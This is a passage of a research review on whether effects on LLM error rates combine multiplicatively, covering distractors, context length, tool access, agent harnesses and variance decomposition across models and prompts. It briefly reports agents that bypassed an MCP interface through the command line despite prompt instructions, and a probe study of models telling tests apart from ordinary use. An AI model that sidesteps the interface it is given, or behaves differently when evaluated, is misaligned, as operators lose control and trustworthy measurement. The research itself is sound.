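The rivals are an extreme kind of distractor. If a prompt gives two codes for the river and doesn't mark either as correct, even a careful human reader could only guess. The experiment therefore measures the effect of contradictory information more than ordinary distraction. In a deployment, the closest equivalent is an outdated record left next to the current one.

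Liu explains the failures through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence has score s and the other tokens have scores sⱼ, the share a of the evidence is

a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(sⱼ))

which rearranges to

(1 − a) / a = Σ e^(sⱼ − s)

Each other token adds one term to the sum. Thousands of dissimilar tokens may add very little, while a near-copy of the evidence adds about 1. Length and distractors therefore both take attention away from the evidence.

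Liu measured the share of attention that went to the evidence, a, in 126,473 trials with up to 2,048 tokens. The logarithm of 1/a explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of context length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. These results are correlational because Liu did not intervene on attention.

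A threshold like this could produce a strong interaction. Suppose the evidence, neutral filler and a near-copy each add 1 to the sum. With either the filler or the near-copy alone, the evidence gets half the attention, which is enough. With both, it gets a third, which is below the threshold, so the model would fail only when the two conditions are combined.

### Whether the tasks explain the disagreement

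The two studies agree about retrieval. Llama could still recite the evidence after 30,000 tokens of essays, and most of Liu's models could still find the code in neutral text. The studies disagree about whether length alone causes the losses on reasoning tasks, and the answer depends on whether whitespace and masking are fair tests of length.

Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU and confirmed its result: two models lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. On the retrieval task, however, masking 32,000 tokens of filler raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's error rate to between 46% and 52%, although the same filler did almost no harm when visible. Liu attributes this to the long gaps that masking leaves in the position numbers, which do not occur in training. These gaps could also explain why masked tokens harmed Llama's GSM8K results more than visible essays did, which would be strange if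 masking only removed distraction.

Whitespace is not neutral either. Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B MMLU questions with about 4,000 tokens of different fillers.

| Filler | Error rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 1 |
| Neutral text | 42.5% | 1.04 |
| Masked text | 46.1% | 1.13 |
| Whitespace | 64.0% | 1.56 |

For one model, one task and one length, the "length multiplier" is thus anywhere from 1.04 to 1.56, depending on the filler.

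The difference in tasks explains only part of the disagreement. Adding 7,500 tokens of essays raised Llama's MMLU error rate from 36.8% to 58.2%. Essays are ordinary visible text, so neither position gaps nor the oddity of whitespace can explain this increase. Liu's test of visible neutral text on MMLU stops at about 4,000 tokens and uses a smaller model, so it cannot rule out such an effect. But essays may distract in ways that a repeated sentence does not. Neither study tested a reasoning task with 30,000 tokens of visible neutral text, which would come closest to settling the question. Liu accepts that length may harm reasoning even though competition dominates retrieval.

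### Distractor type and number at a fixed length

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) varied only the content of the context. Three models each received 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and had to find a fact that only one record contained. Each fact was about a character from a novel, such as the name of the character's castle. The table gives the error rate for each kind of distractor.

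| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same fictional world, other kinds of fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same sentence pattern, different characters | 11.1% | 3.3% | about 15% |
| Same sentence pattern, same surname | 0% | 1.7% | about 11% |

Content can matter at a fixed length, but these percentages come from very few failures. Claude's 11.1% is 4 failures out of 36, and it is the only rate that differs significantly from the rate with unrelated records. Technical errors removed 35% of the calls to Claude and 96% of those to Gemma. In related runs, technical errors in Claude's calls became more common as prompts grew longer, so the remaining calls may be the easier ones.

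The study does not establish how many times the matching sentence pattern multiplied the error rate, because no model failed with unrelated records. For Claude, the multiplier would be 11 if its true baseline error rate were 1%, and 111 if it were 0.1%. Claude gave 51 valid answers with unrelated records, which is too few to distinguish between these two baselines.

Ghaffari and colleagues then varied the number of decoys. They gave the smaller Gemma 3 4B a sentence stating a secret code among 50 other sentences, some of which they replaced with decoys that repeated the code sentence with a different number. Each measured rate comes from 15 trials. The last row, which is not from the paper, gives the error rate for picking one of the codes at random.

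| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error rate | 0% | 33% | 67% | 60% | 93% | 87% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Random choice | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 83% | 91% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

Two decoys caused two thirds of the possible damage, and increasing the number from 5 to 35 changed almost nothing. These results are close to what random choice would produce. As in Liu's experiment, the decoys contradict the evidence and nothing identifies the right code, so the model could hardly have done better than by guessing.

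This saturation rules out a constant multiplier per distractor. The second decoy doubled the measured error rate, but a multiplier of 2 per decoy would predict an error rate of 133% with three. A multiplier estimated between 5 and 35 decoys would be almost exactly 1, and the first decoy has no multiplier because the baseline is zero. Switching to odds does not produce a constant multiplier per decoy either. With k decoys, random choice fails with probability k/(k + 1), so the odds of failure equal k. Adding another decoy multiplies the odds by (k + 1)/k, which is 2 for the second decoy but only 1.1 for the eleventh. Doubling the number of decoys does double the odds, but this rule does not cover the step from none to one.

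The theory in the same paper gives a different curve. It assumes that the model loses the evidence once any distractor's attention score passes a threshold. If each distractor independently stays below the threshold with probability q, then N of them all do so with probability q^N, and accuracy is at most

A = a₀ + (1 − a₀) · q^N

where a₀ is the accuracy of a model that has lost the evidence. Each distractor here multiplies the success rate above the floor a₀ by q, so even this simple theory has a constant multiplier for successes and none for failures.

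### Similar distractors and reasoning effort

Distractors that resemble the question also make models reason longer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets. They gave the models each question alone or with one of three distractors: a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", a misleading passage that a language model had written for that question. When distractors were more similar to the question, the models were less accurate and produced more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning seems to come from the distractor's content and not its length. The extra reasoning may not cause the errors, because a confusing passage could produce both.

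Models differed in which type of distractor raised their error rates more on MultihopRAG, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.0% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 59.0% | 36.7% |

The hard negative, a passage written to mislead, multiplied Gemini's error rate by 4.2 and the other two models' error rates by only 1.2. An unrelated document raised DeepSeek-R1's error rate far more than the hard negative did. An analyst would therefore need to know both the type of distractor and the model before choosing a multiplier.

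The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 80%, is a relative fall in the harmonic mean of the 11 scores. It can't be converted into an error multiplier because the harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest scores. The figure comes from a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, for which one score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of that model's scores fell by about 45%, from 48.5% to 26.8%.

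### More text can also mean more work

Long inputs often contain more items for the model to process, and these are not distractors because the answer depends on all of them. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, separated the number of items from input length. They asked 16 models to process between 2 and 2,000 items at once, for instance to count the positive reviews in a list of film reviews. They used only items that a set of comparison models had classified correctly when given one at a time.

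Success fell slightly as the number of items rose to about 100, then dropped to below 20% for every model at 2,000. Adding irrelevant sentences to each item raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens but left success about the same at any given number of items. Across all prompts, the success rate had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Among prompts with equal numbers of items, the correlation with length was close to zero. However, a label marked the added sentences as irrelevant, which made them easy to ignore.

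Workload alone can produce such a collapse. If a model has a 0.1% chance of misjudging each item, independently of the others, it gets every item right in 90% of lists of 100, 37% of lists of 1,000 and 14% of lists of 2,000. Doubling the list from 100 to 200 items multiplies the share of lists with at least one error by 1.9, but doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies that share by 1.4. A "length multiplier" measured on lists of reviews would include this effect, so it would not apply to a single question about a long contract.

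### How irrelevant text weakens an answer

Irrelevant text can do harm even when it doesn't suggest a competing answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", which lowered the score the model gave to "Berlin". A sentence about the capital of France raised that score, so not all irrelevant text does harm. Liu's neutral filler did almost no harm, but Liu's prompts contained the answer, whereas the model in this experiment had to recall it from training.

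Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss to about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. When irrelevant text is present, these heads attend partly to it, promote words related to it, and pass on less information from the question. The weaker contribution from the question accounts for most of the lost support for the right answer.

Blocking these heads from reading the context recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks and four open models, and kept most of the benefit of helpful context. With the context blocked, the heads' attention returns to the rest of the prompt. This fits the idea that distractors and other text compete for a shared resource, but the experiments did not vary length and distractors together, so they don't show how the two effects combine.

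### Length and distractors in combination

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) comes closest to a full factorial experiment on context length and distractors. It covers 18 models, and its distractor test combines eight input lengths with zero, one or four distractors. The distractors resembled the correct answer but did not answer the question. For example, when the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave a college professor's advice. Chroma reports that performance fell with input length in all its experiments. One distractor lowered performance further, four lowered it more, and distractors did more harm in longer inputs. Performance also fell faster with length when the question and the relevant sentence were less similar in meaning. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable, because it sells retrieval software,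 which selects passages so that a model need not read everything.

Harm that grows in percentage points can still multiply the error rate by a constant factor, so this finding does not contradict separable multipliers. Testing whether the factor is constant requires the actual error rates, but Chroma charts its results without stating the numbers.

None of the studies described here reports four error rates that could be used for this test. Du and colleagues did not test short prompts with added distractors. Liu gives many of the accuracies only as ranges, and the number of rivals grows with context length. Ghaffari and colleagues do cover all four conditions in one experiment on Gemma 3 4B, which varied the number of sentences and whether they were generic filler or decoys.

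| | Generic filler | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sentences | 0% | 100% |
| 100 sentences | 0% | 100% |

The ratio of ratios is (100% × 0%) / (0% × 100%), or zero divided by zero, so it is undefined. The model never failed with filler and always failed with decoys, so neither column could reveal an effect of length. The longer prompts were also only about 1,400 tokens, which is short by current standards. A useful test would need a task that the model sometimes fails even in a short, clean prompt, and a fixed set of distractors mild enough that the model still sometimes succeeds in a long prompt.

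## Factorial experiments on tools and agent configuration

Tools are easier to cross than context length and distractors, because an experimenter can switch each one on or off separately. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rate for all eight on/off combinations of three tools.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. An agent built on GPT-5.2 had to translate 400 graduate-level theorems from textbook English into Lean, stating each theorem without proving it. A translation counted as a success if it compiled and two judge models each rated its meaning at least 9 out of 10. With compiler feedback, the agent could compile its translation and read the error messages. With symbol search, it could look up names and definitions in Lean's mathematical library. With expert drafting,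 it could request a draft from Herald, a small model trained on Lean.

| Success rate | Neither search nor feedback | Search | Feedback | Search and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 19.75% | 33.00% | 61.25% | 62.00% |
| Drafting | 24.50% | 36.00% | 58.75% | 60.50% |

### Two tools that supply the same information

Without drafting, the agent failed on 80.25% of theorems with neither tool, 67.0% with search alone and 38.75% with feedback alone. Search therefore multiplied the failure rate by 0.83, and feedback multiplied it by 0.48. Applying both multipliers predicts a failure rate of 32.4% with both tools. Adding the percentage-point reductions predicts 25.5%, and multiplying the odds ratios predicts 24.0%. The measured rate was 38.0%, so all three methods overstate the benefit of adding the second tool. Multiplying failure rates comes closest, but it predicts 129 failures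 when there were 152.

The likely cause is that the two tools can substitute for each other. Both draw on the same installation of Lean, and the compiler's error messages already reveal most of what a search would find, such as a name that does not exist. The tool logs support this explanation. Giving search to an agent that already had feedback prevented few failures but saved some trial and error, cutting compiler runs from 1,496 to 1,050 on the 384 theorems with complete logs.

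The choice of baseline could also make the tools appear to substitute for each other. GPT-5.2 answered only once in the configuration without tools but worked in a loop of up to 24 steps in all the others. Each tool's separate effect therefore includes any benefit of the loop, and adding two such effects counts that benefit twice. The row with drafting avoids this problem because all four of its configurations use the loop. In that row, search raised the success rate by 11.5 points without feedback and 1.75 points with it, so most of the interaction remains.

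The published confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty in these interactions. Averaged over the other tools, search added 6.8 points (95% interval 3.6 to 10.0) and drafting added 0.9 (−2.1 to 4.0), which implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for each. An interaction's standard error is about twice as large, because a main effect is half the sum of two simple effects, while an interaction is the difference between them. Search added 12.4 points without feedback and 1.2 with it. The difference, 11.1 points before rounding, is about 3.4 standard errors from zero.

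These figures test whether the effects on error rates add. The evidence against the effects multiplying is weaker. The ratio of ratios is 1.17 without drafting and 1.13 with it. If the eight rates are treated as independent, the average of these two ratios is about two standard errors from 1, the value expected if the effects multiply.

Drafting raised the success rate by 3.9 points without feedback and lowered it by 2.0 points with feedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a draft may anchor the agent to a poor starting point once it could do better by repairing its own work. However, the apparent reversal could be due to chance, because the two effects differ by 5.9 points, about 1.9 standard errors from zero, and the loss of 2.0 points is less than one standard error from zero.

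Search and drafting barely interact. Without feedback, multiplying their separate effects gives a predicted failure rate of 63.0%, close to the measured 64.0%. This is weak support for separability because drafting had little effect by itself.

The full set of tools roughly halved the failure rates of three models. The rate fell from 80.25% to 39.5% for GPT-5.2 (a multiplier of 0.49), from 71.5% to 34.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48), and from 72.0% to 34.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.48). This supports the stronger separability claim, that multipliers carry over between models, but only for one bundle of tools and three models with similar baselines. Zhang and colleagues also infer that compiler feedback matters most for all three models. However, they tested Claude and Gemini only with every tool or with none, so the evidence for this inference comes only from GPT-5.2.

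### Tools that help only when the model calls them

The wording of a prompt can determine whether an agent uses a tool it has. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models the same questions in five wordings, with and without tools. The table shows the error rate with tools divided by the error rate when the model reasoned without them, averaged over wordings. The ratios come from rounded accuracies, so the smallest are approximate.

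| Questions about | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.13 | near 0 |
| Music notation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Financial tables | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Access to a program that computes the answer directly removed most errors on molecules. On financial tables, where the model still has to combine the values the tools return, every model did worse with tools. Replacing these tools with dummies that always replied "no information" lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so most of the harm came from working in the tool loop. The multiplier for tool access therefore varies by task, even for one model, though within music notation it was almost the same for all six models.

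The tools gave identical answers under every wording, but the models did not always call them. In one example, the question was how many heavy atoms a molecule contains. Qwen3-8B called the counting tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted in prose and answered incorrectly.

The error rate under a given wording depends on how often the model makes a call:

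error rate = (1 − c)·e₀ + c·e₁

Here c is the share of runs with at least one tool call, e₀ the error rate in runs without a call and e₁ the error rate in runs with one. Suppose e₀ is 50% and e₁ is 1%. If the model calls the tool in every run under one prompt wording and in 80% of runs under another, the error rates are 1% and 10.8%. Switching from the first wording to the second then multiplies the error rate by about 11, though the same change might have no effect on a model without tools.

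Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the accuracy gap between two models varied across the five wordings. For molecules, the median range was 17 points when the models had to call the tools and 2 points when the researchers put the tool's report into the prompt. The range was wider with tools than with reasoning alone in 37 of 60 comparisons and narrower in two, though they treat these counts as exploratory. They detected no widening for molecules when models used their built-in tool-calling format instead of plain text, so the interaction between wording and tools also depends on the interface.

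Sometimes a model needs an instruction before a tool has any effect. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) added physics tools to coding agents in *HEPTABENCH*. In preliminary runs, GPT models in OpenAI's Codex harness never called these tools until the researchers told them in the system prompt that the toolkit existed and was preferable. Claude models in Claude Code used the tools without that instruction. Testing the tools without the instruction would therefore have shown no benefit for the GPT models.

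In the same study, a ceiling effect prevented a comparison of the tools' benefit between models. On eight symbolic calculation tasks, the physics tools reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate from 92.5% to 21.3%, a multiplier of 0.23. GPT-5.5 completed all 80 trials without the tools, so it had no failures to reduce, and the researchers did not run it with them. Haiku's prompt also instructed it to use the tools, so the 0.23 multiplier reflects the combined effect of the tools and the instruction.

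### Five parts of an agent's configuration

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran a much larger factorial experiment. A coding agent had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for instance one that estimates the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images. The researchers varied five things:

- the information given about the specialist model, from nothing to a full recipe (four levels);
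- whether the agent wrote out its reasoning and kept it in context (three levels);
- how strongly the prompt told it to check its answer (four levels);
- the time limit, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes;
- the size of the underlying Qwen3.5 model (three sizes).

These make 432 configurations. The researchers ran each one five times on four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs.

On three of the tasks, the specialist outperforms the agent's own language model. For these, Wiedmann and colleagues measured the share of the gap that the agent closed:

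G = (S − B) / (R − B)

S is the agent's score, B is the language model's score on its own, and R is the specialist's score. G is 0 if the agent did no better than the language model alone and 1 if it matched the specialist. Because G is a graded score, changes in it are not error multipliers.

Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in G among genuine attempts, which are completed runs that beat a trivial answer by a set margin. Five runs therefore give little information about any one configuration. The experiment can still detect interactions because each comparison pools hundreds of runs across the other settings.

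Information had the largest effect on all three tasks. The best and worst information levels differed by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical standard deviation between repeated runs. Model size had the second-largest effect on average. The effect of the time limit depended on the model. This table shows the change in G from 5 to 20 minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | All completed runs | Configurations with a completed run at every time limit |
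|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | −0.067 (−0.093 to −0.039) | −0.045 (−0.074 to −0.017) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | −0.030 (−0.053 to −0.010) | −0.021 (−0.042 to 0.001) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.025 (0.000 to 0.047) | +0.036 (0.014 to 0.059) |

More time lowered the scores of the small and medium models and raised those of the large one. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that a weak agent uses the extra time to continue an unproductive approach. Selection explains part of the decline, because a run that times out at 5 minutes gets no score but may submit a poor answer if given 20. The last column includes only configurations that completed at least one run under each limit, which reduces this problem. When the researchers required three completed runs under each limit, the small model's decline disappeared, with scores of 0.81 at 5 minutes and 0.82 at 20.

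More time also raised the completion rate for all three models, but it lowered the average score of the small and medium ones. Whether extra time appears to help these two models therefore depends on whether an operator counts only missing answers as failures or looks only at the quality of submitted answers.

The largest interaction was between information and model size. It explained 4% of the variance not attributed to other effects in a DNA classification task, and 13% in a task that involved predicting how RNA folds. In the RNA task, the interaction explained almost as much as model size itself, which explained 14.5% in an analysis without interactions.

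The redshift task also has failure rates, which allow a direct test of multipliers. The table gives the share of completed runs that were not genuine attempts.

| Information given to the agent | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Name of the right specialist | 83.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Name and instructions for calling it | 76.1% | 71.9% | 65.9% |
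| Full recipe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For an agent with no information, going from 5 to 20 minutes multiplied the failure rate by 1.03. Applying that multiplier to an agent with calling instructions predicts a failure rate of 78.7% at 20 minutes, but the measured rate was 65.9%. The difference is only suggestive, since each percentage comes from at most 180 runs. The last row fits the formula trivially, because a full recipe has a multiplier of zero, which makes the predicted failure rate zero regardless of the other multiplier.

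Information about the specialist tool had the opposite effect on the fourth task, a set of multiple-choice astronomy questions. The specialist for this task is weaker than the agent's own language model, so the agent should ignore it. A full recipe for running the specialist raised the error rate from 30.1% to 38.3%. Even without this information, agents nearly always found and used the specialist. The language model alone had an error rate of 3.3%, while the agents averaged 31.5%. A risk table that lists "access to a specialist tool" as a helpful condition would mislead the operator of such an agent.

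The order of importance changed when Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5. Information had mattered most for the Qwen models, and time had mattered little. For Claude, the time limit had the largest effect on all three tasks, at 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for the largest Qwen model. Faster text generation does not explain the difference, because Claude took fewer steps per minute than the Qwen models.

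How a condition was implemented also mattered. Telling the agent to check its work had the smallest effect of the five conditions. When the researchers instead gave it a tool that scored its current answer, average G rose from 0.82 to 0.92 for Qwen3.5-122B and from 0.87 to 0.89 for another open model, Step-3.7-Flash. The tool compared answers with the true solution, which a deployed agent would not have, so these gains are an upper limit on what realistic checks might achieve.

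### Changing the harness

The harness controls what text the model sees and how it can act, so it could change the effect of every other condition. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested five models, each with a simple harness shared by all five and with the harness associated with its own family, such as Claude Code for Claude. The agents handled requests such as refunding a duplicate charge. To succeed, an agent had to gather the required evidence before acting and take exactly the right actions, or none if the evidence did not support any.

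| Model | Failure rate, shared harness | Failure rate, family harness | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.6% | 37.4% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 39.3% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.5% | 42.1% | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 40.7% | 37.9% | 0.93 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 71.4% | 1.11 |

Using a family harness cut failures by about a tenth for each of four models, but raised them for GLM-5.2. The 95% intervals for DeepSeek (a gain of 1.1 to 7.9 points) and GLM (a loss of 2.5 to 11.2 points) lie on opposite sides of zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Each family harness is a different program, so GLM may be a poor match for its harness, or that harness may be poor for any model. Separating these explanations would require running GLM in the other families' harnesses, and the other models in GLM's.

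Configurations with similar failure rates can also fail in different ways. Qwen's two harnesses differed by only 2.8 points overall, but 134 of the 570 cases were solved under only one of them, 75 under the family harness and 59 under the shared one. (A case counts as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded.) On tasks that called for one action, switching GLM from its family harness to the shared one cut the rate of acting too early from 66% to 29% but raised the rate of not acting at all from 1% to 37%. The total failure rate barely changed, but an operator would care a great deal whether an agent issues refunds without checking or issues none.

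### Harness, model and interface together

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses, five models and two interfaces on a single software task. The agent had to perform six operations on an online code repository, such as applying a patch and requesting a review of the change. It worked through either command-line programs or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing a service's operations to a model. The researchers judged success by inspecting the repository rather than relying on the agent's report.

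Five of the harnesses support both interfaces. The counts below combine the main runs of these five with a later round of repeats on the two models that the researchers ran on their own machines.

| | Failures with command line | Failures with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model (27 billion parameters) | 6 of 20 | 1 of 19 |
| Other four models | 1 of 28 | 6 of 29 |
| All models | 7 of 48 | 7 of 48 |

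The interface made no difference on average across the models, but the smallest model failed more often with the command line and the others failed more often with MCP. Alier Forment and colleagues split the results by model size only after seeing where the failures occurred, and the numbers are small, so this reversal is not established and needs further testing.

Four of the six MCP failures among the other models came from GLM-5.2 in the qwen-code harness, where it failed all four attempts with MCP. GLM-5.2 completed the task with MCP in other harnesses and with the command line in qwen-code, and the other models tested completed it with MCP in qwen-code. Testing every pair of conditions would therefore have revealed no problem, though most of these comparisons rest on a single run.

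An agent may also not use the interface it is given. In an earlier set of 21 runs with MCP attached, only six used its tools exclusively, and many worked through the command line instead. Instructions in the prompt made little difference, so the researchers had to remove the command-line credentials to keep the two conditions apart. Without this step, an estimated multiplier for MCP would describe an unknown mixture of the two interfaces.

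The better interface also varies by model on a broader set of tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 258 scenarios that required reading images and acting in simulated phone apps. The agents used tools by writing Python code or by sending structured calls in a fixed format. Structured calls lowered the success rate of Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 7.7 percentage points, Qwen 3.5-397B by 6.6 and GPT-5.4 by 1.2, but raised that of Kimi 2.6. The error multipliers are about 1.12, 1.10 and 1.02 for the first three models and below 1 for Kimi. These multipliers are modest partly because all the models failed more than half the scenarios, so their error rates could not double.

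### The number of tools

Each tool usually comes with a description in the prompt, so adding tools lengthens the context and gives the model more wrong options. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small commercial models had to pick the right tool from a list of 10, 50 or 100. All three were roughly 10 percentage points less accurate with 100 tools than with 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 88.2%, so its error rate rose from 1.6% to 11.8%, or by a factor of 7.4. This factor combines the effects of longer context and more wrong options, because both increased together.

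The effect of extra tools also depends on how the model calls them. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares prompts containing only the relevant tool descriptions with prompts containing 128, most of them decoys from unrelated domains. On average, the longer list lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when models called tools in JSON but raised it by 5.5 points when they called tools by writing code. With a third method, which stored the tools as files for the model to look through, accuracy fell by 32 points, and every model did worse.

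The average gain with code came mainly from a few models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which improved by 35.5 points. According to the paper, these models had struggled with strict rules about data types in the short list, and the richer context of the long one helped them find the right function. Each condition had only 31 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 3.2 points, and small changes are weak evidence. However, the gain for GPT-5.4-mini corresponds to 11 tasks, and the decline with files was consistent across models.

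The kind of decoys used may explain why 128 tools did so little harm under JSON. In the long-context experiments, unrelated records rarely misled models, while records that resembled the evidence did. A list of tools from one company's software, with several ways to update a customer record, could be much harder than a longer list of unrelated tools. Neither *HumanMCP* nor *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* separates the effect of more tools from the effect of more text. An experiment could do so by comparing 100 tools with 10 tools plus enough neutral text to fill the same space.

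The number of tools an agent can use may also differ from the number described in its prompt. Ma and colleagues varied the toolbox from 511 tools to 30 while keeping the same underlying functions, and found no clear pattern in success rates. Their agents searched for tools as needed and kept only a limited set in the context, so a larger toolbox did not fill it. The 30 tools were also broader, and probably harder to use, than the ones they replaced. The average number of steps changed in opposite directions for the two models reported. Between 511 tools and 30, it rose from 50.4 to 61.4 for Qwen 3.5-397B and fell from 27.8 to 23.3 for GPT-5.4.

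Harnesses also differ in how many tool descriptions they put in the model's context. In the comparison by Alier Forment and colleagues, the MCP server offered 44 tools. Four harnesses sent all 44 descriptions with every request, but a fifth, Hermes, sent only seven and fetched the others on demand. Completed MCP runs used a median of about 217,000 input tokens in the four harnesses and 71,000 in Hermes, though other differences between the harnesses may explain part of that gap. Even so, a multiplier for "44 tools" measured in a harness that sends every description would describe a different context from the one the model receives in Hermes.

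## Studies that divide score variance among models, prompts and tasks

Variance studies treat the prompts they test as a sample of all the prompts someone could have written, and estimate how much scores vary across them. Factorial experiments instead compare particular conditions, such as JSON and XML output. If a prompt's effect differs greatly between models, a multiplier measured on one model will not apply to others.

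### Splitting a score into parts

Most of these studies use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972 for psychological and educational tests. A pupil's essay mark depends partly on the topic and the examiner, and the theory estimates how much each contributes. According to Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, the theory treats any single measurement as one draw from all those that someone could have taken. For language models, the score X of one model on one task with one prompt is

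X = μ + T + M + P + TM + TP + MP + E

Here μ is the overall average, and T, M and P are the amounts by which this task, model and prompt raise or lower scores on average. TM, TP and MP are adjustments for particular pairs. MP, for example, is positive if the prompt suits this model better than other models. E is the remainder, which combines the three-way interaction and the random variation between runs. If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of X. Each part's variance is called a variance component, and most studies report it as a share of the total.

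In this invented example, the prompt's own component is zero, but the model-by-prompt component is large.

| Error rate | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Switching from prompt A to prompt B raises Model 1's error rate from 10% to 20% and lowers Model 2's from 30% to 20%. Both prompts average 20%, so the prompt component of the variance is zero. Predictions based on the model and prompt averages are 15% for Model 1 and 25% for Model 2 under either prompt, and each is wrong by 5 points. If these were the only models and prompts in existence, the model-by-prompt component would be 25 squared points, half of the total variance of 50. Assessing whether a prompt effect carries over between models therefore requires looking at this component as well as the prompt component.

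The model-by-prompt component can be above zero even when the multipliers are separable, meaning that a change of prompt multiplies every model's error rate by the same factor. This happens because the equation adds the effects of model and prompt on the scale of the score. If prompt B doubled two models' error rates, one from 10% to 20% and the other from 30% to 60%, a single multiplier would fit both models exactly, but the model-by-prompt component would still make up 7% of the variance.

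### What more tasks cannot average out

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates all the two-way interactions and uses them to predict how precise a planned test will be. Leaving out temperature, and assuming one run per task and prompt, the variance of one model's average score over n tasks and k prompts is

[V(T) + V(TM)] / n + [V(P) + V(MP)] / k + [V(TP) + V(E)] / (n·k)

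Adding tasks shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. If V(P) and V(MP) add up to 16 squared points, a test with one prompt has a standard error of at least 4 points, however many tasks it includes. Using four prompts would lower that minimum to 2 points.

Ignoring how scores vary with the choice of judge and prompt makes large tests look more certain than they are. Messing had language models judge matches from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Adding matches had narrowed the intervals around the result for that one combination.

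Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives the same kind of limit for benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. With one judge and unlimited questions, the share of variance that reflects real differences between systems rises only to

V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × judge)]

For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Anand estimated this ceiling at 0.60. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports a more extreme case with prompts. Noël used 36 pairs of prompt framings to measure whether four models' internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use. With one pair, the corresponding share was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54.

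### Interaction and noise in single runs

A study that runs each combination once cannot separate the highest-order interaction from noise. If a model fails a task under one prompt and passes it under another, the first prompt may work badly for that model on that task, or the failure may be chance. Anand therefore collected three judgments per combination. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service was returning stored answers. If Anand had not noticed this, he or she would have estimated the noise at zero and counted all the actual noise as interaction.

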